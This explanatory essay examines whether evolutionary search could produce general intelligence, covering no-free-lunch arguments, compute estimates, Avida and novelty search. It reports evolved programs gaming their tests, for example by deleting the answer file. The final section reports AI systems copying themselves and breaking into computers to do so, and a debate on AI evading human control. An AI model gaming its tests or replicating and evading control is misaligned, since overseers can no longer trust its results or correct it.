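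Dembski's monograph opens with the claim that any information an evolutionary algorithm outputs must first have been programmed into it. A reply on the Peaceful Science forum, *Biocomplexity article by William Dembski scores 2*, describes a critic named Sal Cordova, who insisted that a genetic algorithm was only repeating what someone had programmed into it, but who failed to find the solution the algorithm had found. A scoring rule can determine the best answer without anyone knowing what that answer is. Dembski can still count the rule as programmed-in information, but that doesn't mean the programmer knew the solution.

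The regress is also a problem for Dembski's own conclusion. A mind that reliably finds good searches does better than chance, so by the same reasoning its ability needs a source. In Intelligent Design the Future's *Irreducible Intelligence*, the last part of the interview, Dembski gives three possible ultimate origins of information: front-loading, brute chance and irreducible intelligence. Stopping at intelligence is a philosophical choice, and someone else could stop at the laws of nature. The dispute is then about why the universe has orderly laws at all. Whatever the answer, it does not limit what natural selection can do once those laws are in place.

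### The word ladder

Holloway has a different argument, which Bartlett cited in support of his no-free-lunch objection to evolving AI. Holloway's Mind Matters article *Evolution And Artificial Intelligence Face The Same Basic Problem* (2020) describes a game in which players turn one word into another by changing one letter at a time, making a real word at every step. CAT becomes DOG through COT and COG, but TRANSMUTATION cannot be turned into PERAMBULATION this way. Holloway uses the game to explain an objection that the mathematician Marcel-Paul Schützenberger raised at a 1966 symposium in Philadelphia. Schützenberger doubted that random changes to something as simple as a string of DNA letters could produce highly complex organisms.

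The two long words differ in only seven of their thirteen letters, but words are scarce among strings of that length. A three-letter string has 75 neighbours, meaning strings one letter away from it. If about 1,000 of the 17,576 three-letter strings are words, a typical string has about four neighbours that are words. A thirteen-letter string has 325 neighbours, but there are about 2.5 × 10¹⁸ strings of that length. Even if English had 100,000 thirteen-letter words scattered at random, the chance that a given string had a word as a neighbour would be about one in 80 billion.

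The example shows that a search that moves in small steps needs a connected path of intermediates, and that some problems have none. This is a real limit on evolution, but it is separate from the no-free-lunch theorem, which is about an average over all possible rules, while the word ladder has one fixed rule, the English dictionary. Paths can also exist where the theorem applies in full. If one in ten thirteen-letter strings were a word and the words were scattered at random, each word would have about 32 neighbours that were also words, and a player could reach almost any other word. Yet no search would predict where the words were better than chance. Conversely, a smooth fitness function can have a high peak that no path reaches, as Häggström allows in a footnote.

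Unlike a long word, a human genome has billions of viable neighbours, because most single-letter changes to human DNA leave fitness about the same. Mutation can also duplicate or invert whole stretches of DNA, and sexual reproduction recombines them. The word ladder has a fixed destination, while natural selection can keep any change that helps. The game also has no scores, only valid and invalid words, so a player who changes letters at random gets no sign of progress. Holloway is right that such a player would usually wander away from DOG. The changes in Dawkins's program are just as random, but its scores favour copies closer to the target.

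Rarity alone does not show that a target is out of reach. Dembski's interviewer cites an estimate by Douglas Axe that only one in 10⁷⁷ protein sequences has a functional fold. A particular phrase of 54 characters is about equally rare, yet the search that locks correct characters in place would find it within 200 rounds about 97% of the time. Experiments are needed to determine whether proteins can be reached through comparable intermediate steps. In *Evolution's Logic of Credulity*, Dembski accused Orr and other Darwinians of confusing what is realistically possible with what is merely conceivable. It is fair to ask them for evidence of actual paths, but the claim that no path exists also needs evidence.

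It can be hard to tell in advance whether a path of single mutations leads to improvement. The Wolfram Institute's *Why Does Biological Evolution Work?* describes a model that mutates simple rules for growing patterns. It keeps a mutation only if the pattern lasts at least as long as before and still eventually dies. In almost all cases, single random mutations allowed progress toward longer-lasting patterns, and some runs reached elaborate patterns that lasted for hundreds of steps. People chose the kind of rule and the goal, so the model doesn't prove that proteins or genomes have such paths.

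Schützenberger thought computer programs were an even worse case than words, because one wrong character can stop a program from running. This is true of most programming languages people use, but a programmer who wants to evolve programs can choose a language in which a program still runs after most small changes.

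## Human intelligence as a product of natural selection

Natural selection is the only process known to have produced general intelligence without a designer. Standard biology holds that it did so unaided, which Dembski denies. If standard biology is right, the no-free-lunch theorems cannot rule out producing general intelligence this way. Several writers also argue that people will be able to do the same with computers.

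The roboticist Hans Moravec compared the situation to the early history of flight. Birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible before people managed it, and he thought intelligent animals should give engineers similar confidence. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set the argument out in three lines:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
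2. If evolution produced human-level intelligence, then we can produce AI before long.
3. So, unless something like a disaster or a decision to stop intervenes, there will be AI before long.

Chalmers uses "AI" to mean a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and "before long" to mean within centuries. He supports premise 2 by arguing that evolution worked without foresight, so people, who have some, should be able to work faster. He admits that evolution might have had supernatural help or enormous luck, so he suggests adding "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises. This makes premise 2 easier to accept and leaves his opponents to attack premise 1.

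*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom 2012) distinguishes two versions of the argument. The first is that blind evolution's success shows that creating intelligence is not extremely hard, so engineers will probably manage it somehow. The second is that computers will become fast enough to run an evolutionary algorithm that matches the optimizing power of natural selection. Only the second bears on whether search can replace human design, because in the first the engineers might design everything themselves.

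### What the argument does to the objection

Bartlett's objection depends on the premise that a process that evolves general intelligence must be good on every problem. Natural selection does not meet this requirement, because it would do no better than chance if fitness were shuffled among genomes. If it nevertheless produced humans, that one case is enough to show that the premise is false.

Natural selection had the physical world to work in, while a search on a computer has only what programmers give it. This difference doesn't make it impossible for such a search to produce intelligence without human design, because a detailed enough simulation of the early Earth would contain whatever regularities made the original search succeed. The programmers would need to know a great deal of physics, but they would not need to know which regularities mattered or design the intelligence themselves.

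This assumes that computers can simulate the relevant physics. Chalmers makes the same assumption in a separate argument about copying the human brain. He notes that Roger Penrose rejects it because Penrose thinks the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. But Penrose regards the brain as a mechanical system, so people might be able to build a machine that uses the same processes.

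None of this says how much computing a successful search would need. That depends partly on how lucky evolution was.

### Why our own existence is weak evidence

Shulman and Bostrom describe two extreme possibilities. A smooth path of small improvements may lead from the first nervous systems to human brains, so that most planets with life end up with intelligent inhabitants. Or workable designs may be so rare that intelligence evolves on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life. Either way, everyone who wonders about the question lives on a planet where intelligence evolved. This is an observation selection effect, like trying to estimate the odds of winning a lottery by surveying only the winners. Our existence is compatible with odds of one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, as long as the universe has enough planets for intelligence to evolve on at least one.

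If the odds were that bad, re-running evolution once would almost certainly fail. Engineers would have to simulate an absurd number of planets.

Philosophers disagree about whether our existence is any evidence that evolution readily produces intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom explain the disagreement with an example in which God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails. Each person wakes in a numbered room, and you find that yours is one of the first ten.

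- The Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA) tells you to reason as if you were a random sample from all the observers in some group, such as all humans. Heads puts everyone in the first ten rooms and tails puts only 1% of people there, so the probability of heads is 100/101.
- The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) adds that your existence favours hypotheses with more observers. Tails creates a hundred times as many people, which exactly cancels the first effect, so heads and tails are equally likely.

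Applied to evolution, SSA makes our existence uninformative, since all evolved observers find that they evolved, however rare they are. Under SIA, the easy scenario gets a boost of 10¹⁰⁰⁰, because it produces that many times more planets with observers like us. Someone who accepts SIA should go on believing that intelligence evolves fairly easily even if all the other evidence favoured the hard scenario by a trillion trillion to one. (The boost doesn't extend to the easiest scenarios of all. If intelligence usually evolved quickly, few observers would find, as we do, that it took about 4.5 billion years.)

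The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) would settle the matter in favour of the evolutionary argument, but it would also require anyone who gives even the slightest chance to a world with infinitely many observers like us to become certain that we live in one. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that many people will object to drawing such strong conclusions from so little. Anyone who shares this objection has to look at the biological record.

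### Octopuses, crows and the timing of evolution

Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), the selection effect guarantees that every step needed for human intelligence happened at least once among our ancestors, but not that any step happened twice. So when separate lineages evolve the same ability, that step was probably not a freak event.

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses later evolved large nervous systems, memory, visual communication and tool use. Crows and ravens, whose ancestors split from ours about 300 million years ago, make tools and deceive each other to protect their food. Without training, a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket out of a tube. Elephants, after about 100 million years of evolving separately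 from us, have abilities comparable to those of non-human great apes. The evolution of these abilities in separate lineages is good evidence that getting from primitive nervous systems to complex learning and memory did not take extraordinary luck.

Luck may still have mattered earlier and later in evolution. All these animals inherited their nervous systems from the same ancestor, and nervous systems may have been very hard to evolve. No other lineage has reached the human level, but this is weaker evidence of luck than it seems, because the first species to get there tends to take over the niche and wipe out its rivals. In slides published by MIRI, Shulman lists three interpretations of animal intelligence. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily, the last stretch from crows or chimpanzees to humans may be hard, or the common ancestor may have been lucky to have a brain design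 that was unusually easy to extend.

The timing of evolution is further evidence about how hard it was for intelligence to evolve. The physicist Brandon Carter and the economist Robin Hanson studied "hard steps", which are steps that would on average take longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing n such steps by time t is proportional to tⁿ, so successful planets that needed many of them usually finish near the end of their habitable period. Suppose the Earth is habitable for 5.5 billion years, of which 1.1 billion remain. Intelligence then arrived when 80% of the time was gone. With seven hard steps, 0.8⁷, or 21%, of successful planets would finish that early, the figure Hanson calculated. With twenty steps the share falls to about 1%, and with a hundred steps it falls to about one in five billion.

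So evolution probably did not need dozens of improbable steps. But the calculation limits only the number of hard steps, not how improbable each one was, and a single step could have had odds of one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. On planets where observers evolve, a nearly impossible step takes about as long as a moderately hard one, because the planets where it took longer have no observers.

Carter used the timing to argue that intelligence is rare. There is no obvious reason for the typical time to evolve intelligence to be close to the lifetime of a star. If it were much shorter, we would probably have appeared much earlier, so he thought it was probably much longer. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that, under SSA, extreme luck is still consistent with the evidence, although many particular versions of it are not. The evidence is strongest for the period after nervous systems appeared, which is probably the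 period that matters most for AI, unless real neurons do something important that the computer models miss.

### The cost of running evolution again

Reproducing evolution would take a vast amount of computation because each generation contains so many organisms, and each one has to be tested. The number of generations alone would not require that much. Roman Yampolskiy (2018), in *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?*, quotes an estimate of 10¹² generations since life began, and a phone's processor carries out more steps than that in an hour.

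Mind Matters used a paper by Yampolskiy to argue that nobody has evolved nontrivial software from scratch. Yampolskiy defines nontrivial software as a program that would take an experienced programmer at least an hour to write. In one project he criticizes, evolution took 5,700 generations to produce a program that printed "hi", and about six million for "I love all humans". He mainly attributes the failure to a lack of computing power, which is a practical obstacle and not a mathematical prohibition. He also considers whether software is unsuitable for evolution, but objects that this would undermine the standard account of how species arose. Software could be unsuitable without undermining that account, because ordinary programs tolerate small changes far less well than DNA does.

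He gives no total of his own but collects other people's estimates. One, by Mahoney, assumes 10³¹ cells with a million DNA letters each, all copied about every million seconds for three billion years. That makes 10⁴⁸ copying operations, or about 10⁵⁰ operations with RNA and protein synthesis included. Mahoney calculated that if computing power kept growing tenfold every five years, the world would have enough to match this by about 2080. But thirteen tenfold increases from his starting figure of 10²⁰ operations per second give 10³³ per second, which is about the rate needed to perform 10⁵⁰ operations in three billion years. The computers of 2080 would therefore take three billion years to finish, and finishing in one year would require almost fifty more years of growth.

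Shulman and Bostrom instead count brain activity, arguing that a search for intelligence has to test how well each candidate thinks. They assume 10²⁵ neurons in all the world's animals, about a tenth of them in insects, and a billion years of evolution. Simulating one neuron for one second takes from about one operation to about ten billion, depending on how detailed the model is. To fit the billion years into one year, a computer would have to run at between 10³⁴ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second. (They print 10³¹ for the lower figure, but their inputs give 10³⁴.) Multiplying these rates by the roughly 3 × 10⁷ seconds in a year gives the totals in the table.

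| Estimate | What it counts | Total operations | What it omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahoney, quoted by Yampolskiy | DNA copying, RNA and protein synthesis in all cells | 10⁵⁰ | Brain activity, the environment |
| Shulman and Bostrom, simplest neurons | All neurons for a billion years | 3 × 10⁴¹ | Bodies, the environment, evolution before neurons |
| Shulman and Bostrom, most detailed neurons | The same | 3 × 10⁵¹ | The same |

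As of September 2025, the largest published estimate of the computation used to train an AI model was about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, for xAI's Grok 4. The lowest total in the table is about 600 trillion times as large. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that ordinary computers become ten times as powerful every 6.7 years. At that rate, closing the gap would take about a century, or less with bigger budgets.

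The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra used a similar idea in a 2020 report on when transformative AI might arrive. According to a 2023 review by Janvi Ahuja and Victoria Schmidt, her "evolution anchor" estimates the computation done by all animals and is one of six biological yardsticks in the report. The blog Cold Takes says that if AI models keep growing and becoming more efficient at the rates the report assumes, even the computation required by its most extreme yardsticks will probably become affordable this century. According to CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, another yardstick, the genome anchor, assumes that an AI needs as many parameters as the human genome has bytes. The genome's three billion DNA letters fit into about 750 million bytes, so what evolution found is small, even though finding it took a great deal of computation.

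The totals in the table leave out the computation needed to simulate an environment, since natural selection tested organisms in the physical world. If the simulation had to be accurate down to the smallest particles, it would require far more computation than is feasible. Testing robots in the real world would avoid this problem, but Shulman and Bostrom point out that repeating important developments might then take millions of years. They think a simpler artificial environment, designed to reward abstract reasoning, would probably work better than a copy of nature. The totals are also based on the assumption that one planet is enough for intelligence to evolve.

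Engineers could save computation in other ways too. Much of natural selection acted on things an AI doesn't need, such as the chemistry of cells and the arms race between immune systems and parasites. Evolution kept producing mutations that had always been fatal. Selection often worked against intelligence, because a bigger brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature. Someone running a search could select for intelligence directly, with a series of gradually harder tests. Shulman and Bostrom say that no one knows whether the total savings would be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and that a successful search might need savings of as many as 30.

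But most of these savings in computation come from human design. A series of graded tests is a scoring rule that people write, and a search that starts with working neurons starts with something evolution had to discover. The evolutionary argument therefore supports the claim that a search with almost no human design could probably produce general intelligence, but only with more computation than anyone can supply. It also suggests that any search small enough for people to run would need some human design.

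### Problems that take evolution too long

Computer scientists have also proved limits on what evolution can do in a given time. Unlike the no-free-lunch theorems, these limits apply to particular kinds of problem, some very simple to describe.

Leslie Valiant's *Evolvability* (2009) treats evolution as a restricted form of learning. Suppose an organism has n proteins, each active or inactive, and every combination has a best response. A circuit in the organism scores points when it gives that response and loses them when it doesn't. Mutation offers a limited number of variants in each generation, and selection depends only on their total scores. A class of responses is evolvable if evolution can get close to any member of it from any starting point. The population and number of generations needed must grow like n² or some other fixed power of n, not like 2ⁿ. With 100 proteins, n² is 10,000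 and 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰.

Suppose that the best response is to act only when proteins 1, 2 and 3 are all active, and that all combinations are equally common. A circuit that always acts is wrong 7/8 of the time. A mutation that makes it require protein 1 reduces this to 3/8, adding protein 2 reduces it to 1/8, and adding protein 3 reduces it to zero. Even a mistaken requirement can help. A circuit that requires only protein 4 is wrong half the time, which is still better than always acting, and a later mutation can swap protein 4 for protein 1. Valiant proved that evolution can find every rule of this kind when all combinations are equally common.

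Suppose that the best response is to act when an odd number of proteins in some particular group are active. A circuit that uses any other group is wrong exactly half the time, even if its group differs by only one protein. With 50 proteins there are about 10¹⁵ possible groups, and the scores of the wrong ones don't help to find the right one, so this is another needle in a haystack. Valiant showed that no other way of representing or mutating the circuits would help. Evolution fails here because it is a black-box search, which uses only total scores. Other learning algorithms can learn such rules efficiently because they also use individual examples.

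Vitaly Feldman and Valiant warn against looking for a "mystical extra power" in evolution beyond that of learning. Valiant suggests that evolution succeeds in stages, and that the environment and the results of earlier stages make each stage's target reachable. He calls this combination "serendipitous", so in his account nobody has to arrange it. His suggestion is about evolution as a whole, and he did not prove that the path to human intelligence has such stages.

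Evolution can also keep improving a population without reaching a local peak, where no single mutation would improve it further, in any feasible time. Biologists often assume that populations reach such peaks quickly. Artem Kaznatcheev's *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes* (2013) tests this assumption on a standard model with N genes, in which the effect of each gene also depends on K others. When K is 0, each gene can improve independently, so the population reaches the peak in at most N improvements. When K is 2, some versions of the model have starting points from which every uphill path to a peak is exponentially long. If a standard assumption in complexity theory is right, every evolutionary process will fail to reach a local peak in feasible time in at least some of the cases where K is 2.

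How quickly evolution reaches a peak depends heavily on the pattern of interactions between genes. When the genes that can reverse each other's effects form a network without loops, evolution always reaches a peak in a small number of moves, according to *Representing fitness landscapes by valued constraints to understand the complexity of local search* (2019). *Computational Complexity as an Ultimate Constraint on Evolution* (Kaznatcheev, 2019) calls it an open empirical question how common the hard cases are in nature.

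These hard cases count less against the evolution of intelligence than they might seem to, because human brains don't have to be at a fitness peak. A population that never reaches a peak always has further improvements available, and Kaznatcheev argues that this is how evolution can remain open-ended on a finite landscape. *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation* (Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues, 2014) is more worrying. It shows that on many fitness landscapes, the time needed to find sequences with a new biological function grows exponentially with sequence length, even when selection favours progress over a broad region.

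General intelligence may be one of the easier things to select for. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* compares theories of how minds solve hard problems in limited time. In some, evolution equips the mind in advance so that its task is easy, but the paper proves that no algorithm can reliably find such equipment with reasonable resources. In a rival theory, evolution only has to select general-purpose problem-solving abilities, which is feasible by the same standard. The individual mind must then solve the hard problems itself, and how it does so remains unclear.

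## Digital organisms and search without a fixed goal

Rerunning natural selection at full scale is impractical, but researchers have run small versions of it on computers since the early 1990s. The ecologist Tom Ray built one of the first, Tierra, and described it in 1991. Its organisms are short programs that copy themselves inside a virtual computer. Copying errors supply the mutations, and the programs compete for memory and processor time. Ray set no task and no score, so a program did well by leaving more copies of itself.

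Shorter programs copied themselves faster and spread, according to *Fundamental constraints to the logic of living systems*. Then parasites appeared, which could not reproduce without other programs. Hyper-parasites and forms of immunity followed, and later some programs began to cooperate. Ray had not planned any of this. But everything that evolved was a way of getting copied, and the first trend was towards smaller programs rather than cleverer ones.

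### Avida and the equality function

Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown created a similar system, Avida, at the California Institute of Technology in 1993. Adami, interviewed in *Digital Evolution*, called Tierra "a proof of concept" and said he had wanted something he could experiment on, as the biologist Richard Lenski did with bacteria. Avida's main addition to Tierra's approach was tasks. *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks* explains that researchers choose some computations and give extra processor time to organisms that perform them.

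In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) used Avida to study how a complicated ability can evolve. Each population started as 3,600 copies of a hand-written program with 50 instructions. Fifteen instructions copied the program and the other 35 did nothing. Mutations could change, insert or delete instructions, and about one in five copies of the original program contained an error.

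An organism could read strings of 32 bits and earn extra running time by outputting the correct result of a logic function. An output with even one wrong bit earned nothing. The hardest function was EQU, short for "equals", which gives a 1 wherever two strings agree. For the strings 0011 and 0101, EQU gives 1001. The language had only one logic instruction, nand, which gives 0 where both inputs are 1 and 1 everywhere else, so organisms had to build every other function from it. EQU takes at least five nand operations, and the shortest program the researchers managed to write for it had 19 instructions.

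Eight simpler functions could also earn rewards. Performing a function that takes at least n nand operations multiplied an organism's energy supply by 2ⁿ, from 2 for the easiest functions to 32 for EQU. An organism that performed all eight simpler functions got about a million times as much energy as an equally long one that performed none. Lenski and colleagues then varied which functions earned a reward.

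| Functions that earned a reward | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|
| All nine | 23 of 50 |
| EQU and six or seven of the simpler functions | 124 of 360 |
| EQU only | 0 of 50 |

The populations in the last row had more chances to find EQU, testing 21.5 million genomes on average, against 12.2 million when all nine functions earned rewards. The ancestor, the language and the mutation rates were the same in every row, so the difference came from the scoring. Many different programs compute EQU, but when only EQU earned a reward, the search was close to a needle-in-a-haystack problem because the scores did not guide it toward any of them. When simpler functions also earned rewards, organisms that performed them served as intermediate steps toward EQU.

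Lenski and colleagues traced one successful population mutation by mutation. EQU appeared at the 111th change in the winning line of descent, in an organism with 60 instructions. Removing any one of 35 of them destroyed EQU, and 22 of those 35 were also necessary for simpler functions. The 110th change destroyed the ability to compute NAND and cut fitness by more than half, and only two organisms ever had the resulting genome. But when the researchers reversed this change in the first organism that computed EQU, EQU disappeared too. An organism on the path to a complex function can therefore be less fit than its parent, provided it lasts long enough to leave offspring.

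Lenski and colleagues expected some readers to complain that they had "stacked the deck" by rewarding useful intermediates. They replied that this is precisely what evolutionary theory requires. That is a good answer to whether mutation and selection can build something complicated out of simpler parts, but it doesn't settle whether nature rewarded the intermediates for any particular organ. The complaint is stronger for AI, because people chose the functions in Avida, graded the rewards by difficulty and wrote an ancestor that could already copy itself.

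However, they did not have to know which steps evolution would take. EQU evolved at least once in each of the 36 environments that left out one or two of the simpler rewards, so no single one of those rewards was necessary. Someone trying to evolve a harder ability might get by with a broad range of intermediate rewards instead of an exact plan, though nobody knows which rewards would lead to general intelligence.

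### Rewarding novelty instead of progress

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley developed novelty search, which scores a candidate by how much its behaviour differs from behaviour the search has already produced, with no reward for progress toward a goal. The method keeps an archive of past behaviours, finds the few closest to the new one, and averages their distances from it. If a simulated robot stops 2, 4 and 6 metres from the three nearest earlier stopping points, its novelty is 4.

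Lehman and Stanley's best-known test of novelty search was a maze. Scoring robots by how close they get to the exit works badly if a dead end runs near it. Robots in the dead end score well, while robots that start on the longer route to the exit score worse at first, so selection removes them. In Lehman and Stanley's hard maze, novelty search found the exit much more reliably than search that rewarded closeness to it. Once many robots have stopped in the dead end, stopping there again earns almost nothing, while a robot that reaches an unexplored corridor gets to reproduce even if it is further from the exit. *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable* examines another benefit that researchers had noticed in several settings, an increase in evolvability, which here means the capacity to produce varied offspring.

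Mazes suit the method because their walls limit where the robots can go. Without an outer wall, robots could keep scoring as novel by driving further into empty space, and few would come near the exit.

A person also has to decide what counts as behaviour. If the floor of the maze has 100 squares and the search records only where each robot stops, there are only 100 possible results, one of which is the exit. If it records the robot's square at ten different moments, there are up to 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, possible results, and the search could spend all its time on new detours. If it records only how often the robot turns, a robot that spins on the spot can count as just as novel as one that escapes. The person who chose to record stopping points had already worked out that location mattered.

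The no-free-lunch theorem also applies to novelty search. The method relies on similar robot controllers producing similar behavior, so shuffling the robots' stopping points among all possible controllers would remove its advantage.

### What open-ended systems have produced

Many researchers in artificial life aim for open-ended evolution, which keeps producing new and more complex forms without a fixed final goal. O'Reilly's *Open-endedness* calls its presence in nature a great mystery that textbooks take for granted.

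Open-ended evolution is difficult to recognize. Channon, in *Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics in a System of Agents*, applied a statistical test of open-endedness to Geb, a system of agents that change their own environment, and reported unbounded dynamics. But such a test examines only a finite record, and a system that has kept producing new forms may still stop later.

Some systems do settle into a stable state. *Self-Replicating Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) describes a grid of cells controlled by small neural networks that replicate, with no training and no objective. In one long run with a "budget" setting, cells kept dying and being reborn, and different lineages survived alongside each other. Across the runs with a budget, the number of living cells usually stayed roughly steady over 1,000 generations. In a run without a budget, the cells filled the grid and few died, which left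 little room for new ones, and the grid settled into stable colonies. The runs with a budget are evidence of lasting diversity, which is easier to achieve than lasting growth in complexity.

None of these systems has produced anything close to general intelligence. Tierra's programs found new ways to copy themselves, Avida's programs computed nine small logic functions, and the robots got out of mazes. Tierra and Avida began with a self-copying program that a person had written. Researchers also design the replicator by hand in evolutionary robotics, so *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* puts the earliest major steps in the history of life beyond the field's reach.

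### Holloway and Marks on endless novelty

Holloway thinks systems of this kind must eventually stop producing anything new. He told Mind Matters that he and Robert Marks, the engineer who developed active information with Dembski, had proved that "it is impossible to generate endless novelty through algorithmic techniques". The title of their 2018 paper makes a weaker claim, that the *observation* of unbounded novelty in evolutionary algorithms is "unknowable".

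The proof rests on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of an object's shortest program, and on a theorem by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin. The idea is roughly this:

1. Measure novelty by complexity. A population with unbounded novelty must eventually pass every level of complexity, however high.
2. To find the complexity of an object, one could run every shorter program and see whether any of them outputs it. But some programs run forever, and Turing proved that no program can tell in every case whether another will stop. This is the halting problem, and it defeats the method.
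3. Suppose that someone nevertheless writes a checker of 10,000 bits that can certify high complexity and never makes a mistake. Use it in a second program, which goes through all strings until the checker certifies one with a complexity above a million bits, and then prints that string.
4. The second program is only slightly longer than 10,000 bits. It has printed a string that supposedly no program shorter than a million bits can print, which is a contradiction.
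5. Every checker therefore has a ceiling, and no algorithm can confirm that a population's complexity will pass every level.

This is sound, but it limits what an observer can certify, not what a population can do. A program of a few lines can print every bit string in order of length. There are fewer than 2ⁿ programs shorter than n bits, so at least one of the 2ⁿ n-bit strings has a complexity of n or more. The program therefore prints strings of ever greater complexity for as long as it runs. This counting argument proves the general result, even though no checker can identify the individual strings above its ceiling. So by this measure, an algorithm can generate endless novelty, and Holloway's stronger claim is false.

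Other researchers have used similar mathematics to reach almost the opposite conclusion. Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil (2018), in *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution and Emergence*, showed that finding the well-adapted states of an evolving system involves undecidable computations, meaning that no algorithm can always complete them. They argue that this undecidability makes the system's behaviour novel and unpredictable, and conjecture that nontrivial evolution needs it. They also give an example of strong open-ended evolution, a system that Chaitin had proposed. (Chaitin's model relies on a source of correct answers to the halting problem, which no real computer has.)

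A narrower version of Holloway's claim is true. If a program uses no outside data or random numbers, its text and a step number are enough to describe whatever it has produced by that step. After t steps, the complexity of its output can therefore exceed the program's length by only about log₂ t bits. Complexity can grow without limit, but extremely slowly, since even 10²⁴ steps allow only about 80 bits beyond the program's length.

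Random mutations can add complexity much faster, since each coin toss adds up to one bit. Most of what they add is noise, though, and a random string has higher Kolmogorov complexity than a useful program of the same length. The measure also ignores running time, so a remarkable result has low complexity if a short program can produce it, even if the program takes a trillion years to run. Kolmogorov complexity is therefore a poor proxy for the insight Holloway has in mind.

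A search for general intelligence doesn't need to produce unbounded novelty, because it can stop once it finds one system that is intelligent enough. Any such system has a finite description. People, for example, develop from a genome of limited length, with the help of a body and an environment. They would be just as intelligent if evolution had produced nothing new after the first humans appeared.

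Anyone making this argument also has to explain why people are exempt. Holloway addressed this in a 2018 Mind Matters parable in which a king's adviser argues that no machine can produce unlimited invention. When the king asks whether invention will end, the adviser replies that the limit applies only to machines, and that we don't know whether humans are machines. But nobody has shown that they aren't, or that human inventiveness has no limit. If people are machines in the relevant sense, the limit applies to them too, and it evidently didn't prevent them from becoming generally intelligent.

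### Quick hacks

Holloway also complained to Mind Matters that evolved programs are full of meaningless code and "tend to optimize for quick hacks instead of fundamental insights". He attributes this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being informative once people make it a target.

*The artificial life lesson*, a newsletter article by adaptivesoftware, describes researchers using GenProg, which repairs software by evolution, on a sorting program. The tests checked whether the output was in order, and GenProg produced a program that returned an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. In another case, the tests compared the output with a file of correct answers, and GenProg produced a program that deleted the file. When a third set of tests limited processor use, the evolved program slept forever.

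These programs did exactly what the scores rewarded, but the scores differed from what the researchers wanted. Researchers can sometimes close that gap. Avida organisms had to get all 32 bits right to earn the reward for EQU, so those that earned it had computed EQU. Holloway goes too far when he says that there is "no way" to get fundamental insights by optimizing an objective. Goodhart's law is a useful generalization, not a theorem. Humans have insights, and on the standard biological account, they evolved through selection for leaving descendants.

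But his point matters for general intelligence, because no one has an exact test for it. People trying to evolve it would have to keep finding and closing loopholes in their tests, and each fix would add human design to the scoring.

Novelty search measures distances between stopping points, which any computer can do. It never calculates complexity, so it avoids the halting problem and Kolmogorov complexity, which Holloway gives as reasons that making novelty the objective cannot work either. However, novelty search rewards only the kind of novelty its designer chose to measure.

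He also cites an experiment by Brian Woolley and Stanley, who combined novelty search with human judgement and found solutions faster than with fully automated search. The resulting programs were also simpler. This is good evidence that human guidance helps, but weaker evidence for Holloway's claim that it is necessary, because Woolley and Stanley compared speed and simplicity.

### Breeders and ecosystems

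A recent dispute concerns what happens if people stop setting the goals for existing AI systems. In *Evolvable AI* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, April 2026), the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels discuss AI systems that can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. They distinguish two scenarios. In the breeder scenario, humans decide what counts as fitness and control reproduction, as farmers do with livestock. In the ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment and human control weakens.

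Tierra belongs to the second kind, although Ray's programs could not leave their virtual computer. Avida falls between the two, since people set the rewards but the organisms copy themselves and nobody picks the parents. Müller and colleagues argue that selfish replication in an ecosystem reliably leads to cheating, parasitism and deception, even among very simple replicators. Tierra's parasites support this claim. They also expect evolvable AI to become dangerous well before it matches human intelligence. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an announcement by Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates the behaviour of far more intelligent animals.

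The philosopher Maarten Boudry agrees that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous but doubts that it is close. He compares current AI systems to domesticated animals in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* He points out that even when researchers apply open-ended methods to coding agents, people choose the benchmarks that decide which agents have offspring. Müller and colleagues object that anyone can copy and modify a model whose parameters are public, which means that many users now do the selecting. Boudry answers that selection by thousands of people is still breeding, as it was with dogs and medieval crops.

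The two sides also disagree about whether selecting for intelligence weakens control. Farmers have mostly selected for traits such as milk yield, which don't help an animal escape, whereas a more capable AI may be better at evading its breeders. Boudry replies that chess programs have become far stronger than any human without becoming harder to control. That is true, but chess programs can only choose moves in a game, so their example is weak evidence about agents that can run code on other people's computers.

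Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, and others in which they broke into computers to do so. They acknowledge that this ability did not come from evolution. Evolution needs inherited differences and many generations as well as copying. The Brighter Side's *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* reports that the April paper described current self-improving systems as confined to sandboxes and dependent on people for maintenance. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction between breeders and ecosystems useful, but say that regulators cannot apply it until someone specifies how to measure when a system has crossed from one to the other.

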